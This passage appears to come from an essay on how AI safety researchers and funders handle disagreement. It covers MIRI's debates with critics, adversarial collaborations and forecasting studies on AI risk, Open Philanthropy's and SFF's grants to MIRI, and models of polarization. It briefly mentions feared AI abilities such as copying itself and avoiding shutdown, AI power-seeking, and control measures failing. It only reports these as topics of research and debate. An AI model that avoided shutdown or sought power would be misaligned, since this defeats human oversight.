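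The conversation clarified a fair amount for several hours' talk among five people, but it didn't change anyone's view of what MIRI should do. Open Philanthropy still had strong doubts when it reviewed MIRI's research in 2016. Better procedure might have helped a little, since the group wandered between topics and spent part of the afternoon on whether Karnofsky had proposed building a particular kind of AI or had only asked MIRI to consider it. But Steinhardt rejected the off-switch problem after Yudkowsky had explained it to his satisfaction, so his choice of problem did not rest on a misunderstanding.

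### Earlier and later exchanges with MIRI

Ten years earlier, a dispute between the institute and Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, ended in more hostility. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard made four objections. He argued that SIAI ignored politics, although companies and governments would decide what the most powerful AIs valued. He also argued that the guidelines left important terms undefined, so rich organisations could interpret them as they liked. His third objection was that only a superintelligence could apply SIAI's definition of friendliness, and that the guidelines set no strict standard for the AI's values until then. Finally, he objected that SIAI treated intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, when learning from experience was just as fundamental.

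SIAI asked Hibbard, one of its critics, to draft an enforceable regulation for safe AI. Both thought this small task worth doing, and he did it. But the discussion also convinced Hibbard that SIAI despised the democratic process and ordinary people, and he compared the exchange to arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He had begun by objecting to SIAI's strategy and ended by objecting to its character, a disagreement that is harder to resolve by argument. Two decades later SIAI, by then renamed MIRI, came to support government intervention.

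Muehlhauser tried a more orderly method with Ben Goertzel, who chaired an AI company and had founded a conference series on artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with a list of beliefs they seemed to share: that AGI was likely within the century, that it might threaten humanity's existence, and that making it go well would take careful effort. Muehlhauser suspected a deeper disagreement about how to reason. His standard was "technical rationality", which combines logic, probability theory and decision theory with what psychologists know about human error.

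Goertzel answered that the mathematical arguments for probability theory assume a reasoner with unlimited computing power, so they don't apply to real minds. Muehlhauser said that real minds can approximate the ideal, and that science works better than tradition because it comes closer to that ideal. They also discussed the goal of turning every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse. Both defined intelligence in a way that allowed a brilliant machine to have this goal. Goertzel still felt the goal was stupid and hoped for a theory that would explain why. Muehlhauser thought it was stupid only by the standards of Goertzel's own goals.

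This disagreement is precise and matters for safety, because someone who expects intelligent machines to outgrow stupid goals has less reason to fear them. Identifying it did not make it easier to resolve. The discussion moved on to consciousness, extrasensory perception and the history of science, and Goertzel said more than once that pursuing a subject would take them too far off topic. Still, their theories of reasoning need not have stopped them working together on a particular system, since Goertzel's own AI design used probability heavily.

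Muehlhauser held a similar dialogue in 2012 with Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University. Wang believed that a learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so nobody can guarantee its friendliness in advance. He thought safety research had to develop from research on intelligence. Even if he and MIRI fully understood each other, they could still have no reason to begin the same project.

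MIRI's most sustained attempt at such a debate was the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of long written chats between its researchers and people with other approaches, including Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, who was then at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy fast but fairly continuously, with clear warning, while MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt jump. The two struggled to find anything to bet on because they expected much the same events over the next few years. They did differ on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky at more than 16 percent.

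Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who previously considered the two equally reliable on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. That is a small shift for so much discussion, and it concerns the speed of progress in mathematics, not whether there will be clear warning before AI becomes dangerous.

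### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had a remedy for debates in which scholars talk past each other and cite only the evidence that suits them. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design and carry out a study together. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists four steps:

1. The opponents identify exactly what they disagree about.
2. They agree on what evidence would resolve it.
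3. They gather that evidence together.
4. They publish the results jointly, whichever side the results favour.

The most useful step is for opponents to say beforehand which result would count against them, because they then find it harder to explain that result away. But they first have to agree on a test, and Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had none for a superintelligence.

Even where tests are available, scholars seldom give up their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and about 41 percent said it was complicated. One scholar in the last group said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. These are participants' own accounts of projects they had chosen to join, so they may make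 the method look better than it is.

Joint tests also take time. According to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture about research on short-term mental storage, one or two joint experiments will not resolve a debate that has lasted a decade. The opponents need a longer programme, which requires substantial funding and willingness on both sides. Organisations that distrust each other's methods may find both hard to secure.

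Consciousness researchers, who also work in a small and divided field, did run a large programme of this kind to test two theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known defender is Stanislas Dehaene, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system forms a unified whole, and its supporters locate it mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither ran the experiments. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, published the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025).

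The consortium showed pictures to 256 people for different lengths of time and measured their brain activity in three ways, including with electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. The researchers did not find this lasting synchrony, although some activity in those areas tracked how long the picture stayed. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing, and frontal areas carried only part of the information about what people saw.

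Both theories had therefore failed tests that their own supporters had accepted. Each side argued that the failures did not undermine the core of its theory, and neither gave up. A worse quarrel broke out in September 2023, after the consortium had presented early results, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that treated it as a leading theory with experimental support. Other researchers thought the letter was unfair and would damage the field.

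Joint design may itself make failed predictions less damaging to a theory. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a separate collaboration about consciousness called INTREPID, explains that when theories try to explain different things, it is hard to find an experiment on which they all make confident predictions. The opponents may then settle for testing a peripheral claim, whose failure would leave the theory mostly intact. Approaches to AI safety differ in the same way, since a theorem about ideal agents and an experiment on a present-day model rarely predict different results for the same test.

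Still, the consortium's members worked together for years without settling their dispute. To do so, they needed a shared procedure and intermediaries whom both sides trusted to run it.

### Sceptics and worried experts on AI risk

Because nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, asked opponents to work on forecasts. It began with a tournament in the summer of 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Participants had four months and incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views.

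In April and May 2023, FRI then tried a smaller, more intensive format, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert spent 31.

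| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

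The gap in the first forecast shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the worried experts lowered their estimates. Many participants did not credit their changes to arguments they had heard in the project. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately. The sceptics expected powerful AI about as confidently as the worried experts did, but thought humans would keep control of the world for centuries longer.

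Participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. The worried experts would be reassured if years passed without evaluators finding the abilities they feared.

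FRI measured how much the answer to such a question should narrow the gap on average. An example with invented numbers shows why that can be less than people hope:

| | Risk now | Chance that the test finds danger | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 20% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Each row is consistent. For the expert, 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, and for the sceptic, 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The two start 19 points apart. If the test finds no danger, the gap falls to 9.5 points. If it finds danger, the gap grows to 24.5 points, because the expert moves further than the sceptic. If the chance that the test finds danger is 30 percent, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 0.3 × 24.5 + 0.7 × 9.5 = 14 points, so this imaginary crux would close about a quarter of the gap on average.

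For the median pair in the real study, one of the best cruxes would close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped for more, but they point out that a single question is unlikely to bring together people who disagree this much, since they would already disagree less if one could. The worried experts' best questions were mostly about alignment research, whereas the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power, so answering one group's questions would often not change the other's views.

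The remaining disagreement seemed to come more from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. In a comment on the FRI summary, one reader suggested that the worried experts rely on such arguments because anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will come, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another reader replied that this was probably the explanation, but that such an argument must still be weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records.

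*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. It traces the dispute over existential risk to beliefs about causes, in particular whether a complex system's behaviour follows from its design or emerges in ways nobody planned. Yudkowsky and Steinhardt differed over a similar question in 2013, when they discussed whether a system that passes its tests could still surprise its makers.

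In 2025 FRI compared the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Both groups had also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. Across all subjects, however, neither group was clearly more accurate. The specialists' better record on AI may not bring the camps much closer on extinction, because participants in the 2023 study had found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux of the disagreement. A sceptic could accept that AI had progressed faster than they forecast and still expect humans to stay in charge for centuries.

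Both groups found it highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People who learn partly by watching colleagues may pay little attention to an opponent's evidence until someone on their own side accepts it.

### The 2025 joint text

In April 2025 two widely read publications gave opposite pictures of the future. *AI 2027*, whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July some of these writers attended a two-day workshop and tried to find a strongly held disagreement about the near term, but to their surprise they could not.

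*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which the two teams agree. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher from neither team, drafted the statement, and the others revised it until they accepted it as their view. Many of the points depend on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

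The *AI 2027* team granted that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, they accepted, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably move to other tasks, and businesses will adopt AI fairly gradually. They also agreed, "though only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. They would not be very surprised if AI at the end of 2029 still could not reliably book a flight.

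Kapoor and Narayanan granted that if someone built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the result would not be normal at all, and their view would have failed or stopped being useful. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they expected this to reveal little about whether AI could replace people at work. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that rapid AI progress in secret could be catastrophic.

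The workshop had much the same result as the search for cruxes in the 2021 conversations and the FRI study. Well-informed opponents kept finding that they expected similar things for the next few years but disagreed about what would follow. More debate can't do much to resolve such a dispute, because neither side yet has the evidence that would change the other's mind. Where they disagree still matters, because it determines which projects the disagreement affects. All five wanted outside audits of AI companies, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, none of which depends on whether strong AGI comes in 2030 or after 2070.

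Some joint work does depend on agreement on research approach. The *AI 2027* team considers alignment extremely important for strong AGI because they expect other means of control to fail as AI becomes more capable than people. Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment is useful but expect those other means to help manage the effects of AI. This disagreement hardly affected the two teams' policy list, but it could easily stop them from agreeing on how to divide a shared research budget.

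The teams were free to choose topics on which they agreed, and nobody had to pay for anything or give up a project, so their joint statement is weaker evidence than a joint study would be. But they were still working together on measurements that would show early on which of the two futures is coming. Kapoor and Narayanan already think their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

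## How funders decide on research they doubt

A funder has to either pay or refuse when an organisation applies for money, whereas opponents writing a joint text can leave their main dispute open. The funder can also pay for only part of what the organisation wants, which lets it act on a doubt without treating the doubt as certain. Between 2012 and 2020, Holden Karnofsky and his colleagues first refused MIRI money, then gave it a little, and eventually paid for more than half its budget.

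### Karnofsky's refusal in 2012

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* appeared in May 2012 on Less Wrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. A year earlier, Karnofsky had been unsure whether SIAI's existing donors should stop giving. He now thought withholding money would probably serve SIAI's own mission better than donating. He had three main objections to SIAI's plan.

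Karnofsky's first objection was that a Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous even if its designers did everything SIAI asked. Even if SIAI had a formal argument for the AI's safety and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because nobody would have tested the theory before the world's fate depended on it. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or that use the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the risk, because the AI's picture of the world could also be wrong in a way that nobody noticed until the AI had already changed a great deal.

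He also accused SIAI of ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it for the driver to accept or reject, whereas an agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that a very capable tool could help people test ideas about friendliness safely. He thought SIAI seemed to be encouraging work on agents, which he considered more dangerous. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that developers that reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply SIAI's theory.

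His third objection was that the theory would probably never matter. He saw a more than 90 percent chance that SIAI's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless, since more limited AI tools might transform the world first. He therefore expected SIAI's research to have no effect, but thought that any effect it did have would be to raise the risk of human extinction.

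Karnofsky doubted the organisation as well as the plan. SIAI had few impressive endorsements, and it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 percent of its 2009 budget. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when so much was at stake. He rejected this argument and pointed out that prominent people at SIAI rejected it too.

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft of Karnofsky's post, told him that his complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect in ways SIAI had never clearly explained. In a comment under the post, he listed recent improvements, including a donor database, a strategic plan and regular checks on the bank accounts. Yudkowsky added that SIAI could not have made them if donors had waited to see them before giving. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that many of the changes had cost very little and came from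 a beginner's guide to running a non-profit. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had been unable to run the organisation himself, and that donations had kept it running until it found somebody who could.

That is a fair answer to the advice to withhold money, because the reforms cost little but SIAI had to survive long enough to hire the person who made them. The answer doesn't address Karnofsky's objections to the research. On tools, Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what to learn. Karnofsky had read the essay and found the argument too vague to address his point about ordinary software. Both men published longer replies that summer.

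Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply from SIAI, and said he would probably try to raise money for the institute if it convinced him. He and his colleagues kept talking to the institute, including at the October 2013 meeting with Steinhardt and Amodei.

### The 2016 review

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had made the risks of advanced AI one of its main causes, partly because of those conversations. It considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI had a budget of roughly $2 million a year, and the money would have let it hire four to six more researchers.

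Few people were qualified to judge the work, because it didn't belong to any one academic field. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for five of its best recent papers or results. Four dealt with "logical uncertainty", the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. For example, someone who hasn't computed a distant digit of pi might reasonably give it a one in ten chance of being a 7, although the digit is already fixed. The fifth was about reflection.

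Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. MIRI had not yet written up the last result, on "logical induction", so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, judged it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda as a whole.

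The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The paper on reflection was an exception, and its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Altogether, Open Philanthropy compared the output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. (Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, is how the leading companies now build their models.)

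Steinhardt and Amodei argued against MIRI's strategy in 2013, so MIRI had some reason to question their neutrality. But the outside reviewers were not much more impressed with the technical quality of MIRI's work. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.

Before the review, MIRI had predicted that readers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss the work, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the bad reviews were only weak evidence against the work. Suppose that good but unfamiliar work impresses one reader in ten, and poor work one in a hundred. A reader is then almost as likely to be unimpressed by good work (90 percent) as by poor work (99 percent), but ten times as likely to be impressed by good work. However, an organisation that had made no real progress could have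 made the same prediction.

Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for MIRI instead of the larger sum. It had "strong reservations" about the research but was unsure of its own assessment. If MIRI was right, the money would matter a lot, because few traditional funders would support such unusual work. MIRI expected safety to be harder than other groups did, and Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from some people looking for ways standard approaches might fail. Open Philanthropy's advisers and staff generally agreed that MIRI also deserved some support for its early writing on the value alignment problem.

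The funder also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had led some mainstream researchers to dismiss the problem, or to avoid working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It thought someone could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the figure that it felt best signalled its attitude. Disagreement about research approach thus reduced the grant to a third of what MIRI might have received, but did not prevent it.

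### Dewey's 10 percent

In 2017 Dewey published a personal account of his doubts about "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. He and others had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for it, through conversations with MIRI and several drafts. None of the drafts captured MIRI's views well or persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff. Dewey fell back on a simpler argument:

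1. Advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and in many cases people won't be able to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many design mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. Developers should therefore start by working out such an account.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called this a decent summary but wanted to change the third step. He thought small mistakes early in the design could make an AI extremely hard to align later. He expected a serious flaw would usually just stop the system from working. Dewey and Soares still disagreed about the value of the research, but they now had a short version of the argument they could both work from.

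Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete theoretical description of this kind to repair or design a real AI system. It also bothered him that so few AI researchers supported the work. He knew that a lack of support could be misleading, because he thought MIRI's decision theory was a major advance even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had studied that theory had told him it was good, and he had no comparable group of AI researchers vouching for agent design.

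He then estimated the chance that the research, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build safe AI. He put this at about 20 percent, assuming that little other safety research took place. But other people were working on AI that learns to reason from human examples and feedback, which he found more promising. If that approach succeeded, MIRI's theory would add little. Because of this other work, he lowered his estimate to around 10 percent, and said the decision should be based on that figure.

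MIRI's own confidence was one reason he didn't go lower. He considered its researchers thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about the dangers of AI, and they were far more optimistic about the work than he was. He thought it would be a mistake to give them only a 1 percent chance of being closer to the truth than he was. This approach is generous, but it only helps applicants the funder already respects, because every applicant believes in its own research and confidence alone can't count for much.

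A 10 percent chance is much larger than the tiny chance Karnofsky refused to bet on in 2012. Dewey wanted someone to fund the work, particularly because other funders were likely to neglect it and MIRI could use the money immediately. But he expected it to attract fewer new researchers to AI safety than other projects would. He wanted enough of the work to continue for people to learn whether it applied to real systems, and for AI researchers to come across it and perhaps take it up. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for that, and he was ambivalent about funding its expansion.

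### How the grants grew

Open Philanthropy's later grants were much larger than the first. The table lists its general support for MIRI.

| Award date | Amount | Period | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year, renewal likely | Uncertainty about its own doubts, MIRI's past contributions, variety in the field |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive outside review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
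| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Much the same pros and cons, with a committee setting the amount |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The same as in 2019 |

The four grants total about $14.6 million. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) gives the date of the first. The third includes money that Open Philanthropy added in November 2019, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). Good Ventures provided $6,243,750 of the last grant, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020), and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided the rest.

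The 2017 review came from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. The reviewer was very positive about logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. On the invented figures above, one impressed reader is such strong evidence that, even combined with eleven unimpressed ones, the result would favour good work over poor work by about 3.5 to 1. Open Philanthropy therefore had good reason to be more hopeful, although most of its advisers had not changed their minds.

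In 2017 the balance of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", but it had become more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants to other AI safety groups by then, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. In 2020 it still saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before.

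MIRI (2020) calculated that it would receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy over two years, or roughly 60 percent of its expected budgets. That is nearly nine times the 2016 rate. Going by what Open Philanthropy published, the disagreement shrank somewhat in 2017 and hardly at all after that, while its funding for MIRI kept growing.

A change of procedure may explain part of the later growth in MIRI's grants. From 2019 a small committee of staff and outside advisers set the amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how each member divided a fixed budget among several organisations and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. If one of five members allocates $5 million to an organisation and the others allocate nothing, it gets $1 million. A keen member could raise MIRI's grant without persuading anyone else. It is unclear from the totals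 whether the sceptics had become less doubtful or the enthusiasts had asked for more.

Grants can also grow because a funder has more money to give away and less time for each recipient. Open Philanthropy admitted that it found it hard to understand these organisations well enough to set the right grant amounts, and that it was not scrutinising them as much as it ideally wanted to.

MIRI later said that its confidential research, which took up much of its effort in those years, had failed. This fits the reviewers' doubts but does not prove that the grants were a mistake, since a project with a 10 percent chance of success can be worth funding even though it will probably fail.

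### Letting one enthusiast decide

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported SIAI in its early years, pays for grants through a procedure that gives enthusiasts even more power. Tallinn designed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for simulation. A round works roughly like this:

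1. The funder picks a panel of "recommenders", who read the applications.
2. For each applicant, every recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more.
3. The recommenders discuss their biggest disagreements and revise their estimates.
4. The funder decides how much money each recommender will direct.
5. A program takes the recommenders in turn. At each turn it gives $1,000 to whichever applicant that recommender thinks would do the most good with it, after counting what the others have already given.
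6. The funder can accept or change the result.

In this example, two recommenders each have $50,000 to direct, and there are two projects, one in mathematical theory and one in testing AI models. The invented figures below show how much good each recommender expects from a dollar given to each project.

| | Theory: first $50,000 | Theory: next $50,000 | Testing: first $50,000 | Testing: next $50,000 |
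|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Doubter | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 |

The enthusiast spends every turn on theory, because 10 is more than 5, and the doubter spends every turn on testing, so each project ends up with $50,000. If the two had pooled their budgets and followed the averages, testing would have received both the first $50,000 (at 7) and the second (at 5.5), and theory would have received nothing. The funder could still favour the doubter by letting them direct $75,000 and the enthusiast $25,000, but theory would then get the enthusiast's $25,000, which the doubter couldn't block.

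Whether a funder should let any one recommender approve a grant depends on which mistakes it most wants to avoid. If each recommender has a 30 percent chance of recognising a good but unusual project, a panel of six who judge independently has an 88 percent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.7⁶). But if each also has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a bad project for a good one, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9⁶). If the bad projects are merely useless, the funder loses some money. If some are dangerous, a procedure without a veto is much harder to defend, because a recommender who thinks a project is harmful has no more power to stop it than one who thinks it is worthless.

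A recommender who objects to a grant can publicly disendorse it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists two disendorsements of the Charter Cities Institute alongside a recommendation of $119,000. As a counterweight, the fund added an artificial recommender in that round, which averages everyone's estimates and directs a share of the money. In 2025 it directed about a tenth.

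MIRI has benefited from the procedure. In 2024 the fund had a main panel of six recommenders and two panels of three, one for projects concerned with fairness and one for freedom. MIRI's recommendation of $54,000 came entirely from the freedom panel. In 2025 its recommendation was $1,607,000, with 97 percent from the freedom panel, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The main panel's small contribution that year may have had little to do with doubt, because two of its members, Soares and Malo Bourgon, work for MIRI, and the fund's rules have barred recommenders from funding organisations in which they have an interest. The 2024 figures are better evidence of enthusiasts overriding doubters, though for a much smaller sum.

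The procedure also depends on having an enthusiast on the panel. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who served as a recommender in both years, wrote about an earlier round that gave out $9.6 million. He thought there was more money than good places to put it, so an applicant mostly had to convince one person that funding it was better than doing nothing. But he found that most of his fellow recommenders reasoned like effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He disagreed deeply with the movement and felt he had largely failed to get his main concerns across.

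### When a field has few funders

A scientist whose method one agency dislikes can usually apply to another. Critics of AI safety funding say the field has too few large funders for this to work, so one funder's opinion about method limits what everyone can study. MIRI's history gives this criticism some support, since MIRI's three critics from the 2013 meeting, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, all took part in the 2016 decision.

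The problem is worse when donors copy one another. If nine out of ten donors follow the tenth instead of judging a project independently, that one donor's error affects all ten decisions. Open Philanthropy was aware of this danger. In 2016 it worried about how others would interpret the size of its grant, and it later said that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had gone deeper than they had.

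The money is still concentrated. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants, all on behalf of Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86 percent of this, about $30 million, went to work on AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also fund research through the AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023 and has over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its other backers include Tallinn and several foundations. Researchers who think these companies are doing harm may not see that fund as much of an alternative.

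Defenders of large funders can reply that such a funder has a special reason to support research it doubts, because that research may have no other funder. Open Philanthropy made this argument for its first grant to MIRI. MIRI could have survived a refusal in 2016. It expected to raise between $1.6 million and $2 million that year without Open Philanthropy, and a single fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 donors. By 2020 a refusal would have removed more than half of MIRI's budget, so generous funding had made it more dependent on the judgement of a funder that still doubted its research.

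The reply also depends on the funder's goodwill, which MIRI was more likely than most to receive. Open Philanthropy considered MIRI's values particularly close to its own and had known its staff for years. An unknown researcher with an equally strange method is unlikely to get 100 hours of a programme officer's time. Mowshowitz thought reputation and personal connections strongly influenced his round too, and that applicants did better if they fitted familiar ideas about how to do good.

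Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to bring in other donors. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists projects that the fund's recommenders would support beyond the money he provided. In 2025 the fund also began offering matching pledges, which it pays only if an organisation raises money elsewhere. Most of the money recommended for MIRI that year was a matching pledge of $1,392,000, so it depended on other donors' support.

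## How distrust of opponents' evidence divides a small community

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI millions of dollars while remaining sceptical of its research. Doubting a group's findings therefore doesn't rule out funding it, but it does prevent learning from it. If researchers ignore evidence because of who produced it, one camp can gather good data for years without changing anyone's mind in the other. Philosophers of science have used computer simulations of small research communities to study how this happens.

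### A choice between two methods

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to science. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains it with doctors who can prescribe an old drug or a new one. Every doctor knows that the old drug, method A, works half the time. The new drug, method B, is slightly better, but the doctors start out knowing only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse, and have to find out which.

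Each researcher starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how probable they think it is that B is better. The simulation then repeats three steps:

1. Each researcher uses the method they currently think better a fixed number of times.
2. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. They revise their credence in the light of these results by Bayes' rule.

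The success rate of A is already known, so researchers learn only from trials of B. If every researcher's credence that B is better falls below 0.5, nobody tests B again and the community keeps the worse method permanently. Otherwise, results accumulate until everyone is almost certain that B is better. When researchers fully trust each other's results, every simulated community reaches agreement, usually on the right method.

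### How trust falls with distance

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, changed the third step. Suppose Ian reports a result to Jill, who can't see how carefully he worked. She judges his reliability by his opinions, and if he believes something she thinks is false, she takes his data less seriously. They consider this defensible, though they don't claim it is perfectly rational, and they think similar habits are widespread. Most scientists, for example, ignore known quacks.

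In the main version of the model, Jill's certainty that Ian's result really occurred is

certainty = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − p)

Here d is the distance between their credences, m sets how quickly trust falls with distance, and p is the probability Jill gave to such a result before she heard about it. She then applies Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. It averages the credence she would have if the result occurred and the credence she would have if it didn't, weighted by her certainty. With a little algebra the two steps reduce to one:

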